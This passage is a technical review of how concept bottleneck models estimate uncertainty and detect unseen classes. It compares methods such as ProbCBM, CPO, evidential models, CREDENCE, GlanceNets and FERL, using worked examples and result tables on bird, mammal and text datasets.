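The first part is the doubt that would remain even if the model had the right value of *p*, so it is aleatoric. The second part measures how much the candidate values differ, so it is epistemic. Three very different states give the same total:

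| Candidate values of *p* | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Everything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Better labels do not remove this limit. Collins and colleagues trained models on concept labels graded between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no labels. A detector trained this way can learn to output 0.5 for a hidden flank, but *c* is still its only output. The variance can also be low when the detector is wrong. If it mistakes the leopard's spots for stripes and outputs 0.99, the variance is only 0.0099.

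### Concepts as distributions

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent each concept in an image by a cloud of points instead of a single value. The model, ProbCBM, works as follows:

1. For each concept, a small module predicts the centre of the cloud and its variance in each of 16 dimensions. The cloud is a normal distribution.
2. Each concept has two learned anchor points, $z^+$ for "present" and $z^-$ for "absent". A point *z* from the cloud gets a probability that depends on which anchor is closer:

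$$p(c = 1 \mid z) = \text{sigmoid}\big(a(\lVert z - z^- \rVert - \lVert z - z^+ \rVert)\big)$$

3. The concept probability is the average over 50 random points.
4. The concept uncertainty is the geometric mean of the 16 variances, which measures the volume of the cloud.
5. A linear layer combines the points for all concepts into a point for the class, and softmax turns its distances from the class anchors into class probabilities. The volume of the resulting class cloud measures the class uncertainty.

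In one dimension, with anchors at −1 and 1, a tight cloud and a wide cloud around 0 both give a probability of 50%, but the wide cloud has higher uncertainty. A wide cloud far beyond the "present" anchor can give a probability near 100% and still have high uncertainty.

Two opposing pressures in training determine the size of the cloud. A small penalty pushes every variance towards 1. When the answer is predictable, the concept labels push the variance down, because a wide cloud puts some points near the wrong anchor. When the answer is not predictable, this downward pressure is weaker, so the volume should track ambiguity in the training images. But training does not teach the model what volume to give a leopard, since the module that predicts the variance has never been trained on one. Kim and colleagues describe such distributions as mainly capturing uncertainty in the data, as opposed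 to uncertainty in the model's parameters.

ProbCBM adds modest overhead because it needs a module for each concept, but developers can skip the sampling and use the mean of each concept's distribution. On CUB, skipping the sampling lowered accuracy only from 68.0% to 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary CBM. On AwA2, ProbCBM reached 88.0% and the ordinary CBM 87.7%.

Kim and colleagues tested ProbCBM's uncertainty by covering a 64-by-64-pixel square in the centre of each image and counting how often the uncertainty rose. It rose for a larger share of images in ProbCBM than in three other models whose uncertainty they measured by entropy: an ordinary CBM, a CBM with dropout left on, and a concept embedding model (CEM), which passes a list of numbers for each concept to the label head instead of a single value. ProbCBM's uncertainty also rose more when the covered area was larger or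 the colour change was stronger. When they sorted the test images into ten equal groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had lower accuracy on both concepts and classes.

Class-level labels can create ambiguity. In AwA2, for example, every deer has the labels "spots" and "horns", including deer photographed without either. ProbCBM gave both concepts high uncertainty for such a deer. That is useful for correcting the training data, but every image in these tests, including the deer, came from a known class.

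### Conflicting evidence on covered birds

A later comparison did not reproduce ProbCBM's advantage on covered images. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, compared ProbCBM with two CBMs whose only uncertainty signal was *c*(1 − *c*). One was trained in the standard way and the other with a new method called CPO. They rescaled all the uncertainties to between 0 and 1, placed blocks of different sizes at random positions on CUB photographs, and measured the change in uncertainty for correct concepts.

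Uncertainty rose more consistently in both plain CBMs than in ProbCBM, whose values changed little and in no clear pattern. The two plain CBMs differed modestly overall. Standard training concentrated the increase in a few concepts, while CPO spread it more evenly.

In individual photographs, ProbCBM can report low uncertainty about concepts for which the standard CBM reports high uncertainty. For one bird whose label includes a multi-coloured tail, the standard CBM gave that concept a probability of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 1.00. ProbCBM wrongly gave it a probability of 0.00, with an uncertainty of 0.00. For another bird, labelled as having grey legs, ProbCBM gave that concept a probability of 0.00 and an uncertainty of 0.09. These examples exaggerate the contrast because Penaloza and colleagues selected each concept for having the highest uncertainty in the standard CBM, and any other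 model will tend to look more certain on concepts chosen that way. The experiment with random blocks is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this selection.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain some of the conflict. Kim and colleagues always covered the centre of the image, where the bird usually is, while random blocks can miss the bird. Penaloza and colleagues ran the block test on training images, which the models had already fitted. In their main experiments, they also trained both parts of ProbCBM jointly, whereas Kim and colleagues trained the concept detector first. Finally, Penaloza and colleagues multiplied the variances instead of taking the geometric mean. The product ranks images in the same order but stretches the scale. If all 16 variances fall by 10%, the geometric mean falls by 10% and the product by 81%. This makes the size of a change in ProbCBM's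 uncertainty hard to compare with the size of a change in *c*(1 − *c*).

*Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes only the favourable result, and its summary of earlier work lists the rise in uncertainty on obscured images as an established property of ProbCBM. Given the 2025 comparison, developers should check for this rise on their own images before relying on it.

CPO improves each concept's predicted probability instead of adding a second number for uncertainty. During training, the model draws a random concept vector from its own predictions and learns only from the concepts where the draw differs from the label. On average, this multiplies the usual correction by the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. If a concept is present and the model gives it 0.9, standard training applies a correction of 0.1 and CPO one of 0.01. If the model gives it only 0.1, the corrections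 are 0.9 and 0.81. CPO therefore does little to push an already high probability all the way to 1.

In one case, Penaloza and colleagues tracked the concept "white underparts" for a single bird as they altered the photograph:

| | Original | Cropped closer | Bird blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, probability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Standard CBM, uncertainty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| CPO, probability | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
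| CPO, uncertainty | 0.82 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

When the block covered the bird, the standard CBM switched from predicting presence with near certainty to predicting absence with near certainty. CPO's response was more appropriate, but its uncertainty was already 0.82 in the original photograph. Penaloza and colleagues observed that CPO gives higher uncertainty for most concepts. As with class entropy, a high average does not by itself separate problem cases from ordinary ones.

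Another experiment tested robustness to wrong labels by flipping 10% to 40% of the concept labels in training. CPO lost less accuracy than standard training, while ProbCBM was very sensitive to the errors. This matters for any dataset with careless annotation, but both this experiment and the one with covered images used known classes.

### Correlations among concepts

ProbCBM gives each concept a separate distribution, so its uncertainty about one concept is unrelated to its uncertainty about another. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced a model that represents how concepts are related. For each image, it predicts an average raw score for every concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the scores vary together. It then draws sets of scores from the distribution these define, converts them to probabilities, draws a yes or no for each concept, and averages the label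 head's predictions over the resulting concept vectors.

In the earlier photograph, which shows either a horse or a tiger, stripes and hooves each have a probability of 50%, so both raw scores average 0. Suppose each score has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −3.6, which means that a high stripe score usually comes with a low hoof score. If a person confirms the stripes and the stripe score becomes 2, the average hoof score falls by (3.6 / 4) × 2 = 1.8. The probability of hooves drops from 50% to about 17%, whereas an ordinary CBM would leave it at 50%.

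The model still measures uncertainty about a single concept by how close its probability is to 0.5. The variance of the concept's raw score is not a reliable second measure, because yes-or-no labels do little to determine it. For example, a stripe score fixed at 0 and one that varies widely around 0 both give a probability of 0.5, so they fit the stripe labels equally well. The covariance adds information about combinations of concepts, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty about stripes is aleatoric or epistemic.

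It does improve calibration. Over ten training runs, the average Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) of the concept predictions, both multiplied by 100, were:

| | Artificial data, Brier | ECE | CUB, Brier | ECE | CIFAR-10, Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 28.8 | 22.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| CEM | 29.3 | 23.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 24.8 | 13.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
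| Stochastic CBM, one covariance for all images | 27.7 | 20.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Stochastic CBM, covariance for each image | 25.6 | 15.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

The autoregressive CBM uses the concepts it has already predicted to predict the next one. It was best on the artificial data, but the stochastic CBM with a covariance for each image was best on both sets of photographs. On CIFAR-10, where a language model proposed the concepts and CLIP assigned them to images, the stochastic CBM's calibration error was less than half that of the CBM with yes-or-no concepts.

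The stochastic CBM took about as long to run as an ordinary CBM, while the autoregressive one took 15 times as long. The stochastic CBM's main drawback is its memory use. It has to predict 6,328 numbers to describe each covariance matrix for 112 bird concepts, and about 398,000 for the 892 concepts used for CIFAR-100.

These calibration results concern known classes. On known birds, a probability of 0.5 from this model is a better estimate of how often the concept is present. The experiments did not test whether the probabilities stay calibrated on a new species.

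### Concepts with an amount of evidence

Evidential models are designed to represent directly how much the data support a prediction. They were first used for classes. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) replaced softmax with a network that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, and reported better detection of out-of-distribution inputs. The network assigns each of *K* classes evidence $\alpha_k$ of at least 1. The uncertainty, called vacuity, is *K* divided by the total evidence. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses vacuity as its measure of epistemic uncertainty.

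Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models*, applied the idea to concepts in photographs of skin disease. For each concept, their model, evi-CEM, outputs evidence for presence, α, and for absence, β. The probability and uncertainty are

$$c = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Unlike the variance, *u* can distinguish balanced evidence from a lack of evidence:

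| α | β | Probability | *c*(1 − *c*) | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Ideally, a thoroughly studied but ambiguous spot on the skin would get (50, 50) and an unfamiliar one (1, 1). The loss that Gao and colleagues used does not encourage this. When the concept is present, the loss is

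$$\psi(\alpha + \beta) - \psi(\alpha) + \ln \beta + \tfrac{1}{\beta} - 1$$

where ψ, the digamma function, grows roughly like a logarithm. When the concept is absent, α and β swap places. For a concept that is present, the loss is 0.11 at (9, 1), 1 at (1, 1) and 4.14 at (1, 9). Evidence for the right answer therefore pays off, while evidence for the wrong one is expensive.

Suppose the concept is present in exactly half the images of a certain kind. At (50, 50), the average loss is 3.63 because the model always has plenty of evidence for the wrong answer. The lowest average loss, about 0.95, occurs when α and β are both near 1.3, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.75. This minimum does not depend on the number of training images. Even after thousands of examples, a model that minimises this loss will give high uncertainty to ambiguous concepts in known classes, so high *u* does not distinguish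 unclear images from unfamiliar ones.

It is also uncertain whether *u* would rise on an unseen class. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) states that evidential classifiers are expected to have high vacuity on unseen inputs, and attributes their caution away from the training data to the design of the loss. But evi-CEM computes each amount of evidence by applying a linear function to the concept's internal features, replacing negative results with zero and adding 1. A leopard whose features produce two negative results would get (1, 1) and the maximum uncertainty. If its spots instead strongly activate features associated with stripes, it would get a large α and low uncertainty. As in Hein and colleagues' result on softmax, larger activations can increase confidence even on unfamiliar inputs.

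Gao and colleagues used 3,218 photographs with concept labels from dermatologists and kept 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", that each appeared in at least 50 images. The task was to classify each condition as malignant, benign or non-neoplastic. The averages over three runs, in percent, were:

| | Concept AUROC | Concept accuracy | Diagnosis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 69.2 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
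| CEM | 71.0 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| ProbCBM | 74.6 | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| evi-CEM | 80.5 | 90.3 | 77.3 |

AUROC measures how well a model ranks images with a concept or diagnosis above images without it, so it does not test the uncertainty estimates. The concept predictions clearly improved, but the diagnoses did not. One possible reason is that the model does not use *u* directly when making a diagnosis. It mixes a "present" and an "absent" list of numbers in proportion to α and β, so multiplying both α and β by ten leaves the mixture unchanged.

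In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues did use the uncertainty. They trained evi-CEM on 13,305 images whose concept labels came from a vision-language model trained on dermatology rather than from experts. Some of these labels were unreliable, so they flagged concepts with *u* of at least 0.6, collected 50 positive and 50 negative examples for each, and used these to correct the labels. The concept AUROC rose from 72.9% to 78.6%. Choosing concepts for correction by their uncertainty also improved diagnoses faster than choosing them at random. High uncertainty can therefore help developers find badly labelled concepts. The test does not establish that *u* identifies individual unfamiliar images, and it included no disease category absent from training.

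Computing the evidence takes only two outputs per concept and a single run of the network, but the loss function must be designed carefully if *u* is to measure more than ambiguity.

### Intervals and disagreement among annotators

CREDENCE estimates the two kinds of doubt with different parts of the model. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, built it for text, where a concept might be "the food is good" in a restaurant review. A pretrained language model first turns the text into a list of features and stays fixed throughout training. The rest works as follows:

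1. Five small concept detectors read the same features. They differ in size and in how much dropout they use, so that they don't all learn the same solution.
2. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval for each concept. Such a set of possible probabilities is called a credal set.
3. The variance of the five probabilities is the epistemic uncertainty.
4. A separate output, trained to predict whether human annotators disagreed about the concept or marked it as unknown, gives the aleatoric uncertainty.
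5. The label head predicts the class from the average of the five probabilities.

Suppose the five detectors give 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. The average is 0.65, the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.75, and the variance is 0.005. If they instead give 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.95 and 1.00, the average is again 0.65, but the interval runs from 0.20 to 1.00 and the variance is 0.096. An ordinary CBM that output 0.65 would not distinguish these cases.

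The intervals also limit each class score. For example, an animal classifier built this way might score tigers as 3 × stripes − 2 × hooves. If stripes is between 0.6 and 0.8 and hooves is between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.2 and the highest is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.2. These limits allow any combination of values within the intervals, including combinations that none of the five detectors predicted, so they can be wider than the range of scores from the detectors' actual predictions.

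Mukherjee and colleagues tested CREDENCE on reviews of restaurants and films, on comments labelled by emotion, and on hateful posts. For each dataset, they measured how strongly epistemic uncertainty correlates with wrong class predictions, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the restaurant reviews, they also measured how strongly aleatoric uncertainty correlates with the share of annotators who marked a concept as unknown:

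| | Errors, restaurants | Errors, hateful posts | Errors, emotions | Errors, films | Annotators, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.038 | 0.238 | 0.298 |
| ProbCBM | 0.156 | 0.171 | 0.048 | 0.252 | 0.341 |
| Five separate CBMs | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.274 | 0.356 |
| CREDENCE | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.071 | 0.342 | 0.785 |

The CREDENCE figures are for RoBERTa, a medium-sized language model. CREDENCE's epistemic uncertainty tracked errors better than the alternatives on all four datasets, but the correlations were moderate at best and close to zero for emotions. ProbCBM was slightly better than a standard CBM throughout, so its uncertainty is at least somewhat informative on these texts.

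CREDENCE's correlation of 0.785 with annotators is far higher than the rest, but only CREDENCE learned from the annotators' disagreement, so the comparison isn't like for like. Without the output trained on this disagreement, its correlation fell to 0.356, the same as for five separate CBMs. A version that estimated the noise in the labels without any record of disagreement reached 0.523. Annotators marked 52% of concept values in this dataset as unknown, often because a review didn't mention the subject, so the output may have learned mainly to recognise missing information. For photographs, the closest equivalent would be annotators' notes that a bird's tail is out of view.

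The two estimates appear to capture different things. Removing the aleatoric output barely changed the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and errors (0.287 before, 0.285 after). Mukherjee and colleagues also split the restaurant reviews at the median of each estimate. Among reviews with low aleatoric uncertainty, accuracy was 78.8% when epistemic uncertainty was low and 56.6% when it was high. Among reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty, it was 85.7% and 65.3%. Accuracy was thus at least 20 points lower in both groups when the detectors disagreed more, but slightly higher when the reviews were more ambiguous to human readers.

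These results support treating disagreement among detectors as a warning of error. They are weaker evidence that the disagreement is epistemic, which could be tested more directly by adding training examples and checking whether disagreement falls. The correlation between disagreement and errors rose with the number of detectors, from 0.189 with three to 0.287 with five and 0.312 with 15. Making the five detectors less varied, by giving them all the same dropout rate, lowered it to 0.198.

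The method needs five concept detectors instead of one, concept labels for training, and preferably several annotators for each example. Annotation is probably the most demanding requirement, because the detectors are small and can run in parallel. The detectors share features from a fixed network, which could be a weakness on unseen classes. If the network gives a leopard nearly the same features as a tiger, all five detectors may wrongly agree on "has stripes". Mukherjee and colleagues tested errors and ambiguity within known classes, so the size of this problem is unknown.

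### Unseen classes with familiar concepts

A suitable test would withhold some bird species from training and compare three groups of photographs: known species in plain view, known species with parts covered, and unseen species in plain view. A measure of aleatoric uncertainty should rise mainly in the second group, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty mainly in the third. If a measure rises equally in both, a reviewer can still use it to detect that something is wrong, but not to decide whether to ask for a better photograph or consider a new species.

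Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about individual concepts would miss some unseen species. A new sparrow may have only clear and familiar concepts, just as the leopard clearly had neither stripes nor hooves. Low uncertainty is then correct for each concept.

A species with a few unfamiliar features is easier to detect, provided that the final score still reflects them. CREDENCE averages uncertainty over all concepts. Suppose uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, and a typical known bird scores 0.1 on each of its 112 concepts. If an unseen bird's strange bill raises the uncertainty of three concepts to 1, the average rises only from 0.1 to 0.124. The largest single value would reveal the bill more clearly, but it will often be high for known birds too, because one of their 112 concepts is hard to see. Neither the average nor the largest value helps with the sparrow, because only the combination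 of its concepts is new.

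## Recognising an unseen class from its pattern of concepts

To detect a species that combines familiar concepts in a new way, a model has to compare the bird's whole concept vector with the patterns of the known classes and flag the bird if the vector resembles none of them. In an experiment that withheld whole classes from training, such comparisons worked fairly well on mammals and poorly on birds. They cannot detect a new class whose concept values match those of a known class.

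### Distance to a class's ideal concept list

The simplest comparison uses a list of the concepts that a typical member of each class should have. Zhang and colleagues call this list of zeros and ones a prototype, and use prototypes in place of a logistic regression head. The prototype of a plane, for example, has a 1 for "wings" and "wheels" and a 0 for "ears". The distance from an image's concept vector *c* to the prototype $p_j$ of class *j* is the sum of the differences over all *K* concepts:

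$$d(c, p_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |c_k - p_{jk}|$$

The model predicts the class with the closest prototype. Zhang and colleagues give an example with eight concepts, in which the concept values are (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and the closest prototype is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The distance is 1.4, and the seventh concept contributes 0.5 of it. A reviewer can therefore see which concepts fit the class badly.

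The model learns these lists rather than taking them from an expert. Training moves each prototype towards the concept vectors of its own class and away from those of other classes. Two penalties push the entries towards 0 or 1 and keep the number of 1s small. On CUB, Zhang and colleagues' prototypes have a 1 for 22 of the 112 concepts on average.

To decide when a distance is too large, the model uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from images of known classes that played no part in training:

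1. For each of these images, measure the distance to the prototype of its true class.
2. Choose the threshold *q* so that 95% of the distances are no larger than *q*.
3. For a new image, output every class whose prototype lies within *q*.

The output set can contain one class, several or none, and the model rejects the image if the set is empty. If new images of known classes come from the same source as the images used to set the threshold, the set contains the true class at least 95% of the time.

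Take the earlier classifier of zebras, horses and tigers, with concept values from 0 to 1 for stripes and hooves. The prototypes are (1, 1) for zebra, (0, 1) for horse and (1, 0) for tiger. With a threshold of 0.6, the sets are:

| Animal | Concept values | Smallest distance | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear zebra | (1, 1) | 0 | Zebra |
| Hoofed animal with unclear stripes | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | Zebra, horse |
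| Leopard | (0, 0) | 1 | Empty |
| Leopard whose spots might be stripes | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | Tiger |

The hoofed animal and the clear leopard had the same class entropy but have different prediction sets. The second leopard gets the set "tiger" because uncertainty about its coat moves it halfway to the tiger prototype. With a long list of concepts, uncertainty can also make a known class look like an unseen one. If each of 112 concept values is off by 0.05, a known bird is 5.6 away from its own prototype, which is further than a new species that clearly differs from that prototype in five concepts.

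Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on known classes, and the 95% guarantee failed on birds. On RIVAL10, a collection of ten kinds of object, the model rejected 5.4% of the test images, about as intended. On CUB it rejected 53.3%. The reported 95% accuracy of the CUB prediction sets can only refer to the non-empty sets. Over all test images, the set contained the right species only about 44% of the time. Zhang and colleagues link the rejections to much lower accuracy on test images than on training images. The threshold was probably too strict because the images used to set it lay closer to their prototypes than the test images did. A model like this might reject most unseen birds, but that would be little evidence that it can tell them from known birds, because it also rejects about half of those.

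### Distances based on the training images

A prototype treats every concept as equally variable and ignores relations between concepts. Two distances that black-box detectors apply to internal features can avoid this by using the concept vectors of the training images. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how concept values vary together within a class, and nearest-neighbour distance uses individual training images instead of class averages.

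Suppose "black wings" and "black back" both average 0.5 in some species, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9. One bird has the values (0.7, 0.7) and another has (0.7, 0.3). Both differ from the average by 0.2 on each concept. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for the first bird and 20 for the second, because the two values normally rise and fall together.

Nearest-neighbour distance is useful when a class has more than one typical pattern. Suppose the males of a species have the values (1, 0) and the females (0, 1). An unseen bird at (0.5, 0.5) lies on the class average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but the nearest training bird is 0.71 away.

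On CUB, where the cleaned labels give every bird of a species the same values, much of the variation around a class average comes from the detector's mistakes. If the detector often misjudges wing and back colour together, the Mahalanobis distance treats that pattern as normal.

### Rejecting an input before labelling it

A model can also check the image itself. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, added a decoder to a CBM, which tries to redraw the image from the model's internal values. Some of these values are the named concepts, and only those go to the label head. The rest serve only to redraw the image. A GlanceNet computes concept values for every input, but refuses to give a label in either of two cases:

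- The input's internal values are too far from the centre of every known class.
- The redrawn image differs too much from the original.

Marconato and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of the training images, so the two checks together accept at least 90%.

They tested the model on the leakage problem that Mahinpei and colleagues had demonstrated with handwritten digits. After training only on 4s and 5s, the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the other digits. The researchers measured leakage as twice the gap between the accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones and the 50% expected from guessing. Leakage was about 2% for the GlanceNet, compared with 28% for an ordinary CBM. Most of this improvement comes from the rejections, because the researchers replaced the label of every rejected digit with a random guess. Without the rejection step, the GlanceNet's leakage was about 30%.

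In a second test, the training images showed simple shapes near the centre, and the test images showed the same shapes elsewhere. The GlanceNet rejected almost all of the test images because of its redrawing check. This prevents leakage, but a model meant to recognise shapes would be rejecting known classes only because the shapes had moved. A large redrawing error therefore does not prove that a class is new. GlanceNets also need a fair number of concept annotations, which *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) counts as one of their two main drawbacks.

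### Whether the learned concepts can describe an input

Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, developed a score for whether a model's concepts can describe an input at all. Their model, ConceptTime, classifies recordings such as brain waves or motion-sensor readings. It finds its concepts without annotations, and people interpret them afterwards:

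1. A forecasting network predicts each reading from the earlier ones. The model divides the recording into segments at points where the readings deviate strongly from the forecasts.
2. It summarises each segment by statistics of the forecasts and their errors.
3. A clustering method groups the training segments into 8 to 32 concepts, each with a centre.
4. A new segment gets a weight for each concept. The weights are larger for closer centres and sum to one, and the label head receives only these weights.

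The weights have the same weakness as softmax probabilities, because adding a constant to all the distances does not change them. If a segment is at distances of 1 and 3 from two centres, the weights are 88% and 12% (with a scale of 1). A segment at distances of 11 and 13 gets the same weights, although neither concept describes it well. The fidelity score keeps the information that the weights discard:

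$$F(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n\tau} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j\right)$$

where *n* is the number of segments, $d_j$ is the distance from segment *j* to its nearest centre, and τ is the median of such distances in training. With τ equal to 1, a recording with only the first segment scores 0.37 and one with only the second scores 0.00002. Because the formula averages over segments, one strange segment in a long recording lowers the score only a little.

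Abeywickrama and colleagues tested the score on altered recordings and changed conditions, but not on unseen classes. As they added more noise to motion recordings, its AUROC rose from 86% to 99%, while scores based on softmax stayed near 50%. A more realistic test used recordings of machine bearings under four operating conditions, all with the same three classes (healthy bearings and two kinds of fault). The score distinguished new conditions from the training condition with an average AUROC of 66.6%, compared with 52.8% for softmax confidence. Results varied widely between pairs of conditions, and catching 95% of the recordings from new conditions meant also flagging 72% of the familiar ones.

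Softmax confidence was much better than fidelity at finding errors on known classes. Abeywickrama and colleagues ranked brain-wave recordings by each score and measured how far the ranking fell short of a perfect one, which would place every correct prediction ahead of every error. The shortfall was about nine times as large for fidelity as for softmax confidence. The two scores detect different problems, so it makes sense to use both. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn against treating high fidelity as evidence that a prediction is correct, because a model can still misclassify a familiar pattern.

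### Fuzzy rules and the mass left on ignorance

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did test unseen classes. Their method, Fast Evidential Rule Learning (FERL), replaces the label head with a tree of rules about concepts. An ordinary decision tree might send every animal with a stripes value above 0.5 down one branch and all others down the other. FERL's rules are fuzzy, which means that an animal near the threshold follows both branches in part. If the threshold is θ and the transition extends a distance *h* on either side, the share that goes to the "no stripes" branch is

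$$\mu(x) = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\theta + h - x}{2h}\right)\right)$$

and the rest goes to the "stripes" branch. To choose θ and *h*, FERL finds the best threshold in many random resamples of the training data. It uses the median as θ and makes *h* proportional to the spread, so the transition is wide where the data leave the threshold uncertain.

The strength φ of a rule is the product of the shares along its path. Each rule also stores the class frequencies *p* of the training examples that followed it. The rule assigns a mass of φ*p*(*y*) to each class *y* and leaves 1 − φ on "any class", which represents ignorance. FERL combines the rules with Dempster's rule, a standard formula for merging evidence. Before rescaling to a total of one, the combined masses are

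$$m(\text{any}) = \prod_r (1 - \phi_r), \qquad m(y) = \prod_r \big(1 - \phi_r + \phi_r \, p_r(y)\big) - \prod_r (1 - \phi_r)$$

Suppose a tree has only two rules, "no stripes means horse" and "stripes mean zebra", with θ = 0.5 and *h* = 0.2. The masses after rescaling are:

| Stripes value | Strength of horse rule | Strength of zebra rule | Horse | Zebra | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
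| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The prediction set contains every class whose mass is at least the largest class mass minus the ignorance. At 0.6 the limit is 0.46, so the set contains only zebra. At 0.5 it contains both classes, and FERL abstains.

Dempster's rule assumes that the evidence is independent, but rules from the same tree are related. In tests on 30 tabular datasets, using every node of a large tree as evidence reduced the average ignorance to 0.07%. Using only the leaf rules kept it at 22.9% and raised accuracy from 80.6% to 83.2%.

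Ignorance works well for ambiguous concept values but not for unfamiliar patterns. Suppose the tree first tests for hooves and then tests only the hoofed animals for stripes. A leopard clearly has no hooves, so it follows the rule "no hooves means tiger" with a strength of 1, and its ignorance is zero.

FERL partly remedies this by weakening a rule when a value falls well outside the range of the rule's training examples. On tabular data with such extreme values, this raised the AUROC of ignorance as a detector from 23% to 99%. But concept probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, and if the known animals cover that range, no new animal can fall outside it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that the result does not extend to new classes whose values stay within the familiar ranges.

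### Naming the anomalous attributes

To catch the leopard, FERL also checks the concepts that a rule did not use. For each rule, it stores the average μ and standard deviation σ of every other concept among the training examples that followed the rule. The residual of a new animal, in its squared form, is

$$r(c) = \sum_{k \,\notin\, \text{rule}} \left(\frac{c_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

If the animal partly follows several rules, FERL averages their residuals, weighted by the rules' strengths.

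Suppose the tigers that matched the rule "no hooves means tiger" averaged 0.95 for stripes and 0.90 for claws, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. A leopard with 0.05 for stripes and 0.90 for claws has a residual of 324, all from stripes. FERL can thus show a reviewer that the animal fits the tiger rule but lacks the stripes that tigers normally have.

This explanation is possible because the residual is a sum with one term per concept. However, the residual ignores correlations between concepts, so the two birds with wing and back values of (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) both have a residual of 2, although the Mahalanobis distance clearly separates them. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measured how well the total residual detects unseen classes, but not whether the concepts in the explanation are the ones an expert would point to.

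The tree is also less accurate than logistic regression on birds. With all 200 species known, FERL identified 65.2% of the CUB photographs correctly, compared with 70.7% for logistic regression. On AwA2, the figures were 94.9% and 95.8%. When the researchers limited logistic regression to as many concepts as the tree used, its accuracy on CUB fell to 58.1%, so its advantage depends on using many concepts at once.

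### Results on unseen mammals and birds

The image test withheld each of five groups of classes in turn from the whole model. The averages over the groups and three training runs, in percent, were:

| | AUROC | AUPR-Out | FPR95 | Unseen inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CUB** | | | | |
| FERL | 68.2 | 31.0 | 82.3 | 10.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70.2 | 32.3 | 73.3 | 13.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 70.5 | 33.4 | 74.3 | 13.6 |
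| Isolation forest | 58.8 | 25.6 | 89.3 | 8.5 |
| **AwA2** | | | | |
| FERL | 86.2 | 68.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.0 | 67.5 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 88.2 | 67.7 | 54.3 | 53.2 |
| Isolation forest | 81.8 | 55.4 | 78.6 | 39.1 |

An isolation forest scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the rest of the data. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of the known-class validation images.

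Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez do not define FPR95, but their other figures show that it treats unseen inputs as positive. It must therefore be the share of known inputs that a method flags as unseen when it catches 95% of the unseen ones. If it were instead the share of unseen inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones, it would be close to 100% minus the last column. For FERL on AwA2 that would be 42.8%, but the reported value is 75.8%.

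With this definition, the two columns are consistent. FERL can catch 57% of the unseen mammals while flagging about 5% of the known ones, but the remaining unseen mammals look so ordinary that catching 95% would mean flagging three quarters of the known ones. The distance methods are better at catching these difficult cases. At the stricter threshold, FERL leads the Mahalanobis distance by only one point. The main reason to choose FERL is that it identifies which concepts are unusual.

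The AwA2 results may be somewhat optimistic. The concept detector started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes include zebras, tigers and leopards, so its pretraining had already included some of the withheld animals.

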